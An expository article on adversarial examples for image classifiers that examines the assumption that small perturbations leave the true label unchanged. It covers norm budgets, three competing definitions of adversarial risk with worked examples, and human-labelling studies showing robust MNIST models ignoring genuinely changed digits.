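# Imperceptible perturbations and the assumption that the true label stays the same

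## Adversarial examples and what is assumed about the true label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "truck", or emails into spam or legitimate mail. In the best-known cases, a person comparing the original and altered images sees no difference, but the classifier's answer changes.

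Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that class. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a network classified none of the adversarial images correctly, but it still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise some sixteen times larger had left them hardly readable.

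A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by εmn. No value moves by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of values. A colour photograph 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 shifts the total by about 96m. They used the same reasoning to develop the fast gradient sign method, which moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They illustrated it with a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels "gibbon" after the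 change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the illustration, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a panda.

### The target function and the model

Calling "gibbon" an error requires knowing that the altered picture still shows a panda. The target function, f, gives the correct answer for every input. The model, h, is the trained classifier, which should resemble f. Many papers use f for the model and have no symbol for the target function, which makes the target function easy to overlook.

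An attack adds a perturbation β(x) to the input x. Most analyses then assume that

f(x) = f(x + β(x)),

or in words, that the perturbation leaves the correct answer where it was. If the assumption holds and h was right about x, any change in the output of h is an error. If it fails, the change may be the right response, and a model that sticks to its old answer is the one making the mistake.

The assumption dates from the start of the field. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in their introduction that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", but some pages later they wrote more carefully that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, observed that most definitions in the literature did not state the condition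 that the true label stays the same, and relied on a small distance to ensure it. They made it a separate requirement, with an "oracle" in the role of f.

They also worked out that the omission amounts to assuming that f is continuous almost everywhere. This means that every input, apart from a negligible set, has some neighbourhood in which the correct answer is constant. A typical analysis needs a stronger assumption, because researchers usually allow perturbations of one fixed size for all inputs, and the neighbourhood may be very small for an input close to the border between two classes.

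The assumption is attractive because it saves labelling. People have already labelled the images in a standard data set, and each new image made by an attack can keep the label of its original. Without the assumption, a researcher comparing ten attacks would need people to label ten new images for every original, which would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on attacked images to a procedure in which the model requests labels for new points, with the human replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called this label propagation and added that it covers only a small fraction of all possible inputs. Evaluating a model automatically on the rest is difficult.

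### Norms, budgets and the robust loss

Copying labels from nearby points requires a rule for what counts as nearby. The usual rule limits the perturbation's norm, a single number that measures its size. Three norms are common. The ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm) counts how many entries of the input change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any entry. The largest size allowed is called the budget, ε. A norm and a budget together form the simplest kind of threat model, a statement of which changes the attacker may make.

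A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. If all d entries of an image change by ε, the ℓ∞ size is ε and the ℓ2 size is ε√d. A 32×32 colour photograph has three values per pixel, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore permits an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white has nearly the same ℓ2 size, √3 or about 1.73. For a 28×28 greyscale digit, √d is 28, and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4. An ℓ2 budget of 8.4 would allow an attacker to turn 70 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke. The ℓ∞ budget does not allow this, because no pixel may change by more than 0.3, but it does allow all 784 pixels to change by that amount at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly describes the set of inputs within the budget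 as a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

Goodfellow and colleagues gave different reasons for two choices of ε. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. They argued that a classifier should not respond to changes that small, at least when the classes are well separated. For handwritten digits, however, they set ε at 0.25, about 64 times that rounding step, because each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This second reason concerns whether the true label stays the same, not whether people can see the change. The rounding argument also doesn't cover the budget of 8/255 for photographs, which is eight times the rounding step. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues remarked that the perturbations in recent work were usually large enough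 to see.

With a norm and a budget fixed, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed robustness as a single quantity, the robust loss:

R(h) = E [ max L(h(x + β), y) ], with the maximum over all β such that ‖β‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss and E is the average over labelled inputs (x, y). For each input, the formula takes the largest loss that any allowed perturbation β can cause, then averages these worst cases. The label y is f(x), the correct answer for x. The formula does not include f(x + β), the correct answer for the perturbed input, so it measures real errors only to the extent that f(x + β) agrees with f(x). Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, count only perturbations that keep the true label. *Fundamental questions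 on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) sets out three competing measures.

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(h) is the share of inputs that have at least one point within the budget where h's answer differs from the original label. Finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in general, so researchers instead report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which h still gives the original label under the strongest attack they have tried. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than first reported.

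Adversarial training minimises the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues attacked each training image with projected gradient descent, which takes a series of small gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. They then updated the model on the attacked image with its original label. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, the models were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The procedure pushes h towards giving the same answer throughout the region around each training image, whether or not f is constant there.

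A certificate proves that the output of h is constant within a given distance of an input, which no trial of attacks can do. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) describes a check for classifiers of quantum states that either confirms that no state within ε receives a different class or returns one that does. Such a proof is only about h, so the true label could still change within the certified region. If it does, h must be wrong somewhere in that region, because it gives the same answer throughout.

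### From a small norm to an unchanged label

The usual defence of the assumption appeals to human perception. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives a typical version, which is that because the perturbations are so small, people mostly cannot perceive them and they carry no semantic meaning. This conflates two claims: that people do not notice a perturbation with a small norm, and that a change nobody notices leaves the correct answer the same.

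Only experiments with viewers can settle whether people notice a perturbation of a given norm. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the result depends on how long the viewer looks and whether the viewer has a motive to find a difference. They also argued that norms track perception badly. Hardly anyone will notice that an image has been shifted sideways by one pixel, but in most images the change is large in every norm, because pixels along each edge switch between dark and light. This example is consistent with the assumption, which only requires that perturbations with small norms go unnoticed, but it means that the budget excludes many changes a viewer would miss. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, raised the more damaging possibility that a perturbation with a small norm can considerably alter what people see by removing a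 few important edges.

Whether an imperceptible perturbation preserves the true label depends on where that label comes from. Suppose that f(x) is whatever label people give x when they look at it. If they cannot tell x from x + β(x), they have no basis for labeling the two differently, so the label stays the same almost by definition. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) relies on this reasoning when it treats imperceptibility as a guarantee that the content of the image stays the same.

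The assumption that an imperceptible perturbation leaves the true label unchanged cannot hold for every image. One can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog through a long series of images, each imperceptibly different from the last. People call the first image "cat" and the last "dog", so somewhere in between, either an imperceptible step changes their answer or there is a stretch of images for which they have no settled answer. The assumption is safe for images well away from that part of the series.

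When a measurement defines f, an imperceptible change may alter the true label. Borji held that the reference for correctness may be expert judgement or accurate physical measurement, and that the average person's opinion does not settle it. Wang and colleagues gave the example of malicious PDF files, where the oracle is a virtual machine that opens the file and records what it does. The file's appearance does not determine its label, so a change that no reader would see could in principle turn a harmless file into a harmful one.

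*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) contains a mathematical case in which the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of the input's entries. Even a tiny perturbation changes that answer unless it is at right angles to the vector of weights. The paper therefore restricts its adversary to perturbations at right angles to the weights, so a large change in the model's output cannot be due to a change in the correct answer. This is possible because the paper defines the correct answer by a formula, and nobody has such a formula for photographs.

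Being noticed and changing the correct answer are thus separate properties, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life.

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| People do not notice | Every pixel in a photograph of a dog becomes one step brighter; the task is to name the animal. | Someone adds two grams to a parcel just under a weight limit; the task is to choose the postage rate. |
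| People notice | Someone puts a sticker on a stop sign; the task is to identify the sign. | Someone turns the 1 on a cheque into a 7 with a pen; the task is to read the amount. |

A norm budget is meant to admit only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, as in the dog example. If it also admits perturbations that change the true label, as in the parcel or cheque examples, the robust loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer. The budget usually excludes the stickered sign, although a model that misreads the sign has made a clear error.

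### Whether real attackers need to go unnoticed

Security is the most common reason for studying small perturbations, and Gilmer and colleagues asked whether it justifies considering only changes that people cannot see. They classified attackers by the inputs each can submit. The most restricted attacker receives an input they did not choose and may change it only in ways no human could detect. Another may make visible changes that preserve the content, so an altered photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Others may submit any input that could pass as genuine, any input that delivers a required payload, or any input at all.

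The paper gives examples of attackers who don't need their changes to be undetectable. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate cropping or an added border. Spammers create their own image advertisements, so nobody has an original to compare them with. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything that might unlock it. The paper acknowledges that its voice-assistant example, in which innocuous-sounding audio triggers a command, requires some extra assumptions about the device. For attackers who must stay undetectable, the researchers were "unable to find a compelling example".

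They then examined the scenarios that papers on defences had used as motivation. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A forged cheque that only a machine misreads will be discovered as soon as a bank teller compares the image with the transaction. They allowed that subtlety often helps an attacker by making an attack easier to deny or slower to discover, but they found no case in which the attack depended on it. This was a search by five researchers in 2018, and they left open that a realistic case might turn up. Four years later, Borji similarly argued that nobody watches the inputs to a system that processes millions of images, so an attacker has little reason to hide the changes from people.

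Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, added in a footnote that work on small perturbations can still be useful basic research. According to the paper, he and his co-authors had intended the norm-bounded setting in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other settings, but by 2018 the solutions did not seem to do so.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. They altered the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. Any person could still read the digit, but the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six attempts. Training the classifier to withstand larger changes would not have fixed the problem, because the altered images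 were so far from the originals in every ℓp norm that a limit large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits, for which the original label is wrong.

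## How three definitions of robustness treat the true label

If a perturbation can change the true label, anyone counting a model's errors has to decide what to compare its answers with. The model's answer h(x') to the perturbed input x' = x + β(x) could differ from the true label of the original input x, from the model's answer to x, or from the true label of x'. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the literature and named each one. In every case, the risk is the probability that, for a randomly drawn x, at least one x' within the budget meets the condition in the table.

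| Risk | Condition for a failure | What must hold for the failure to be a real error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | h(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') = f(x) |
| Prediction-change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | f(x') = f(x) and h(x) = f(x) |
| Error-region | h(x') ≠ f(x') | Nothing further |

The corrupted-instance risk is the robust loss of Mądry and colleagues, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Published robust accuracy figures estimate one minus this risk. Prediction-change risk, which is what a certificate addresses, does not use the true label. It needs an extra condition because a model that starts out wrong may change to the right answer. Error-region risk is named after the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. It needs no assumption about f because it uses the correct answer for the input that the model actually receives.

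In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues called the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), researchers have studied the exact version much less.

### A worked example on a line

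Let x be a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The true label is "positive" if x is 0 or more and "negative" otherwise, and the attacker may move x by up to 0.1.

If the classifier is perfect, with h = f, the attacker can move an input of 0.06 to −0.04, which the model correctly classifies as "negative". That label differs from both f(0.06) and h(0.06). The same can happen to any input within 0.1 of the border, a stretch of length 0.2 out of a total of 2, so the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are both 10%. The error-region risk is 0%, because h equals f everywhere.

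Now suppose the model's threshold is 0.05, so it wrongly answers "negative" between 0 and 0.05. For the corrupted-instance risk, a positive input fails if the attacker can lower it below 0.05, which is possible between 0 and 0.15. A negative input fails if the attacker can raise it to 0.05, which is possible between −0.05 and 0. These two intervals have a total length of 0.2, so the risk is again 10%. The prediction-change risk is also 10%, since it counts every input within 0.1 of the new threshold. The error-region risk counts every input that the attacker can move to between 0 and 0.05. These inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.15, an interval of length 0.25, so the risk is 12.5%.

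A third model labels every input positive. It misclassifies every negative input, so its corrupted-instance risk is 50%. Its prediction never changes, so its prediction-change risk is 0%. Its error-region risk is 55%, because the attacker can also make positive inputs below 0.1 negative, and the model still labels them positive.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Corrupted-instance risk | Prediction-change risk | Error-region risk |
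|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 (perfect) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.5% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55% |

Corrupted-instance risk, the usual measure, is the same for the perfect classifier and the flawed one. For any threshold t between −0.1 and 0.1, the inputs that fail run from t − 0.1 to t + 0.1, and the risk is 10%, so minimising it won't identify the correct threshold within that range. Prediction-change risk is even worse as the only target, because the constant classifier gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues made the same point about their own definition of robustness, under which a model that gives one answer to everything is robust but useless.

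*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy in the usual way and states that it measures stability rather than correctness.

The corrupted-instance and error-region risks agree if no data lie near the border. Suppose x is never within 0.2 of zero, and is otherwise uniform as before. An attacker can then move a positive input no lower than 0.1 and a negative input no higher than −0.1. Both threshold classifiers answer correctly at every point the attacker can reach, so all three risks are zero for both. For the constant classifier, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks now agree at 50%, because the true label stays the same throughout the ball around each data point. Its prediction-change risk is still 0%, because its answer never changes.

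### Counting only changes that keep the label

Some definitions explicitly require the true label to stay the same. Wang and colleagues added this condition to the prediction-change comparison and measured the distance between x and x' using the features that the oracle uses. A person reading a handwritten 0 ignores most of the background, so a change there should count for little.

One of their results follows from this choice. A model that relies on a feature the oracle ignores is not robust in their sense, however accurate it is on ordinary inputs, because an attacker can change that feature without moving the input any distance as the oracle measures it.

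In the original example on the line, with ordinary distance, the added requirement lowers the perfect classifier's score to 0%. The classifier with threshold 0.05 scores 7.5%, because inputs between 0 and 0.15 can cross its threshold while remaining positive. A third of these inputs lie between 0 and 0.05, where the model is already wrong, so crossing the threshold changes its answer from wrong to right. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, excluded such cases by also requiring the model to be right about x, which lowers the score to 5%. Muthukumar and colleagues required the label to stay the same and the model to be wrong about x'. Their definition also gives 7.5%, but it counts the inputs between 0 and 0.05 because the model misclassifies them even without an attack.

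All these definitions use f(x'), so they bring back the labelling work that the assumption saves.

### How far apart the measures can be

Gourdeau and colleagues gave a case in which the perfect classifier has the worst possible corrupted-instance risk. The input is a string of bits, and the correct answer depends on whether a chosen group of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the correct answer, so if the attacker may flip one bit, the target function itself has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, though its error-region risk is zero.

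*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* describes a similar situation for a classifier of quantum states. If small perturbations can exchange the two classes, a model with accuracy A has a robust accuracy of 1 − A, so raising its accuracy lowers its robust accuracy. Every perturbation involved is what the chapter calls "relevant", meaning that it changes the true class, and a model ought to respond to it. The chapter attributes the apparent trade-off to the distances between the classes, which are a property of the problem rather than of any particular model.

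In these two cases the usual risk underrates a good model. It can also overrate a bad one, as Diochnos and colleagues showed for rules that answer "yes" only when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the correct list has ten bits and a model has learned a list with those ten and ninety others. On random strings, both rules nearly always answer "no", and the model is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Changing the model's answer to "yes" takes about 50 flips on average, because all hundred bits must be 1. The model therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change and corrupted-instance measures. Yet an attacker can make it wrong with about five flips by setting only the ten bits that matter to 1, since the correct answer is then "yes" and the model still answers "no". Diochnos and colleagues found that Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces such overlong lists for many targets.

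### The cost of using the true label of the perturbed input

Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. preferred the error-region definition, but it is hard to apply outside theory. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph can take up to 17 settings, so the ball around one photograph can contain up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. A computer can run h on any image an attack proposes, but people have to supply the value of f. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy* defines the error-region loss but then works with the corrupted-instance loss, on the grounds that the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set. Diochnos et al. had already responded to this kind of objection by arguing that defining a risk is separate from estimating it, so the other two measures could serve as approximations when f(x') is unknown.

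The difficulty also affects learning, because the training data may contain nothing about the inputs an attacker can reach. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrated this with two bits, A and B, that are always equal in the data. The correct answer copies one of them, but no amount of data shows which. A model that copies either bit makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. If an attacker flips A, however, the two rules disagree, so any model has an error-region risk of at least 50% under one of them. The paper extends the argument to all but trivial families of target functions. If the data may follow any distribution, no algorithm can guarantee robust learning of these families from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who flips a single bit.

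Adversarial examples remain under the error-region definition, too. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of random n-bit strings, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise the error to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits. These are real errors, and the result does not assume that the true label stays the same. They cautioned that the result covers uniformly random strings and does not apply to images or speech.

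### Why the assumption cannot hold for every input

On the line, the assumption failed only near the border. The series of pictures that turns a cat into a dog suggests that other problems have such places too, and the same reasoning gives a proof for any fixed budget. Suppose f(x) = f(x') for every pair of inputs no more than ε apart. Take any two images, a and b, and divide the straight line between them into N equal steps, with N at least ‖a − b‖/ε. No step is longer than ε, so

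f(a) = f(x₁) = f(x₂) = … = f(b).

All images would then have the same true label, and there would be nothing to classify. The chains are short. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so 32 steps of at most 8/255 lead from any photograph to any other of the same dimensions, and four steps of at most 0.3 lead from any handwritten digit to any other. Rounding to whole brightness levels makes no difference, since 8/255 is eight levels.

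The argument works in any connected space, meaning one that can't be split into two separate, nonempty open parts, and not only along straight lines. An input is reachable if we can get to it from a in steps of at most ε. Anything within ε of a reachable input is also reachable, and anything within ε of an unreachable input is unreachable, so both sets are open. Because the space is connected, one of them must be empty. The reachable set contains a, so every input is reachable.

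This argument doesn't rule out the weaker condition that Wang and colleagues identified, continuity almost everywhere, because that condition lets the size of the neighbourhood depend on x. The permitted steps keep getting shorter as they approach a border, so a chain of them never crosses it, whereas a chain of steps with a fixed ε can.

The assumption can still hold around the data, because most images along such a chain are blends that nobody would photograph or write. Eykholt and colleagues restricted it to a set of "pure" inputs. They noted that for a large enough ε the ground truth "may itself not be robust", and assumed that ε was small enough to preserve the label around those inputs. Even this may be impossible. Gourdeau and colleagues observed that if the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region, no model can have a corrupted-instance risk of zero unless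 the target function is constant, because the overlapping balls form a chain like the chain of small steps.

### How far apart the classes must be

If the assumption is restricted to the data, it requires data points with different labels to be more than 2ε apart, which researchers can check. Suppose f is constant within ε of every data point, and let a and b be data points with different labels. If a and b were 2ε apart or less, their midpoint would be within ε of both, so it would need both labels, which is impossible.

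That condition is necessary but not sufficient, as a change to the example on the line shows. If the data stay at least 0.2 from zero but the true border moves to 0.15, every data point keeps its label and the two classes are still 0.4 apart, twice the minimum of 0.2. But the attacker can move an input from 0.2 to 0.12, where the correct answer is "negative". The attacker can do this to any data point between 0.2 and 0.25, a range that holds 3.1% of the data. The perfect classifier, with its threshold at 0.15, therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 3.1% and an error-region risk of zero. For a classifier with its threshold at 0, these two figures are swapped, so the usual measure, corrupted-instance risk, ranks the wrong classifier above the right one. The nearest positive data point is 0.05 from the border and the nearest negative one is 0.35 from it. This kind of imbalance leads Muthukumar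 and colleagues, among others, to let the budget vary by input.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. They wanted to know whether robustness must reduce accuracy, as earlier papers had suggested. For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using an exact search in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances they found for training and test images, next to the budgets they listed as typical. The last column is half the smaller of the two distances, the value of ε at which the 2ε condition would fail.

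| Collection | Typical budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget at which the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

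All four collections meet the condition at these budgets. The margin is narrowest for house numbers, where the budget could grow by only about half before the condition failed. Many papers use a budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits, which also meets the condition. Eykholt and colleagues tested at 0.35, just below the limit.

Yang and colleagues used this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a data point by less than r, the point stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier keeps giving the original label. They concluded that the loss of accuracy on these collections comes from current training methods, not from an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness.

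However, the proof is about corrupted-instance risk and doesn't show that the original label is still correct at the perturbed point. In the example with the border at 0.15, the nearest-class rule is the classifier with its threshold at 0. This classifier scores perfectly on the usual measure but gives wrong answers between 0 and 0.15.

The measurements also have limits. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images to obtain them. The house-number dataset had one image that appeared twice with different labels and another that was very noisy, and they removed three of its 73,257 examples. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images. They acknowledged that they had measured samples, not all possible images. They wrote that there may be dogs that look like cats, but that such pictures are mostly absent from these clean datasets. Adding more images could reduce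 the smallest distance but not increase it.

A large ℓ∞ distance between two images is also weak evidence about where the border lies, because one pixel that is dark in one image and bright in the other is enough to make it large. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles would usually be far apart too. The handwritten digits have the largest distances in the table, but researchers have still found changes within the usual limit of 0.3 that alter which digit people read.

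## Handwritten digits: robust models that ignore a changed label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found evidence that small changes can alter which digit people read, reported in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They edited images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, keeping the changes within limits used to measure robustness. They asked people which digit each edited image showed and compared their answers with those of several classifiers, including some of the most robust then available. The same five researchers published an earlier version of the study as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

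### Sensitivity and invariance examples

A model can go wrong on x', a perturbed version of an input x, in two ways. In a sensitivity example, the model's answer changes although the true label does not, as when the panda is classified as a "gibbon". In an invariance example, the true label f changes but the model's answer h does not, so f(x') ≠ f(x) while h(x') = h(x). Tramèr and colleagues also required that the model classify x correctly, that x' lie within the perturbation budget, and that people recognise x' as some digit, which excludes unreadable scribbles.

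Which of the two errors a budget allows depends on ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, so ε* for that 3 is at most 20 in the ℓ0 norm. Sliding the same 3 two pixels sideways changes far more than 20 pixels, but it is still a 3. A model that gives the same answer for every input within 30 pixels of the original must classify the 5 as a 3. A model that is robust only up to 15 pixels can get the 5 right, but its robustness does not protect it against the sideways shift. Any ℓ0 budget large enough to include the shift also includes the 5. The same problem arises in any norm where some change that alters the label is smaller than some change that doesn't.

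One model can have both faults. Jacobsen and colleagues considered two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point is on. Their classifier calculates a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, yet it scores nearly 100% on random test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ten ignored coordinates, so the classifier's answer stays the same. On the outer sphere, an attacker can change the classifier's answer by shrinking the 490 coordinates it uses and enlarging the other ten to keep the point on that sphere. Testing only for sensitivity examples would find nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

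### How the attack redraws a digit

To turn an 8 into another digit, the attack program compares it with the training images of all other digits. It tries rotating each image by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels, slanting it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%, on the assumption that these adjustments leave the digit recognisable. It keeps the adjusted image closest to the 8, perhaps one of a 3.

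For an ℓ0 attack, the program marks the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the brightness range and sorts them into clusters. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8 and uses a generative model of digits to score how plausible each result is. In the paper's illustration, only one of the three clusters is needed to make the 8 look like a 3. Leaving out the unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the image's 784 pixels.

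Under an ℓ∞ budget, the program can't copy pixels from the 3 outright, so it moves every pixel towards the 3 as far as the budget allows. The researchers restricted the program to target digits that gave convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original was a 1. With a budget of 0.4, a new stroke can reach 40% of full brightness, which is visible against a black background.

The program doesn't consult any classifier, so the attack isn't tailored to any model's weaknesses. This also let the researchers judge every model with one labelled set of images, which helped because human labels are expensive. One of the researchers edited another 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

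### Which digits people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

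Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% of people agreed on the other two.

The automated figures may be too high for the 70% rule. The 2020 paper reports 55 ℓ0 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 images instead of 100. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the first number as 48, which brings the total to 100. They also counted only 14 changed labels for the automated attack at 0.3, with 74 unchanged. The published 55% and 21% probably include every image whose most common answer was new, a looser rule that both papers used when choosing images to test the models. The 88% for hand edits doesn't seem to have this problem, because the 2020 paper says that this figure uses the 70% rule.

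### Which digits the models saw

The next table compares the models' usual robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct, with how often they agree with people on the successful automated attacks. "Adversarially trained" refers to the method of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") measures how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce the image, and Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

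| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with new labels at 0.3 | Agreement with new labels at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 still gave the old answer on every image whose label had changed. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger edit is more likely to change a model's answer as well as the true label. The adversarially trained model's 16% was measured at a larger budget than it was trained for, so it doesn't contradict any claim about that model. Binary-ABS was claimed to be robust at 0.4, but its 60% and 8% are shares of different sets. The 60% covers attacks on ordinary test images, and the 8% covers only the edits that changed the label.

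The samples are small. The automated attack succeeded on 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, where 51% is 19 images and 8% is three. The results also depend on the choice of undefended model. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, so it did no better than the robust models.

A comparison of models that differ only in their training budget is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less as the budget rose. Agreement also fell on perturbations larger than the training budget, where the training gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended model on the images whose labels had changed at 0.3 and 0.4.

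Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern in networks they trained themselves. They reused 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study, so their work replicates the comparison between models but not the human labelling. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 from 0% to 88.9% and lowered agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%.

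### A correct proof and a wrong answer

A certified robustness score is proven rather than measured with attacks, so weak attacks cannot inflate it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a digit classifier and proved that, for at least 87% of test images, it gives the original label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that still showed the original digit. It gave the original label on 96% of them, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63% (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate for random guessing among ten digits.

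A model that always kept the original label would do about as well. People gave 37% of the automated images a different label, so the original label was still right for the other 63%. It was still right for 12% of the hand-made images.

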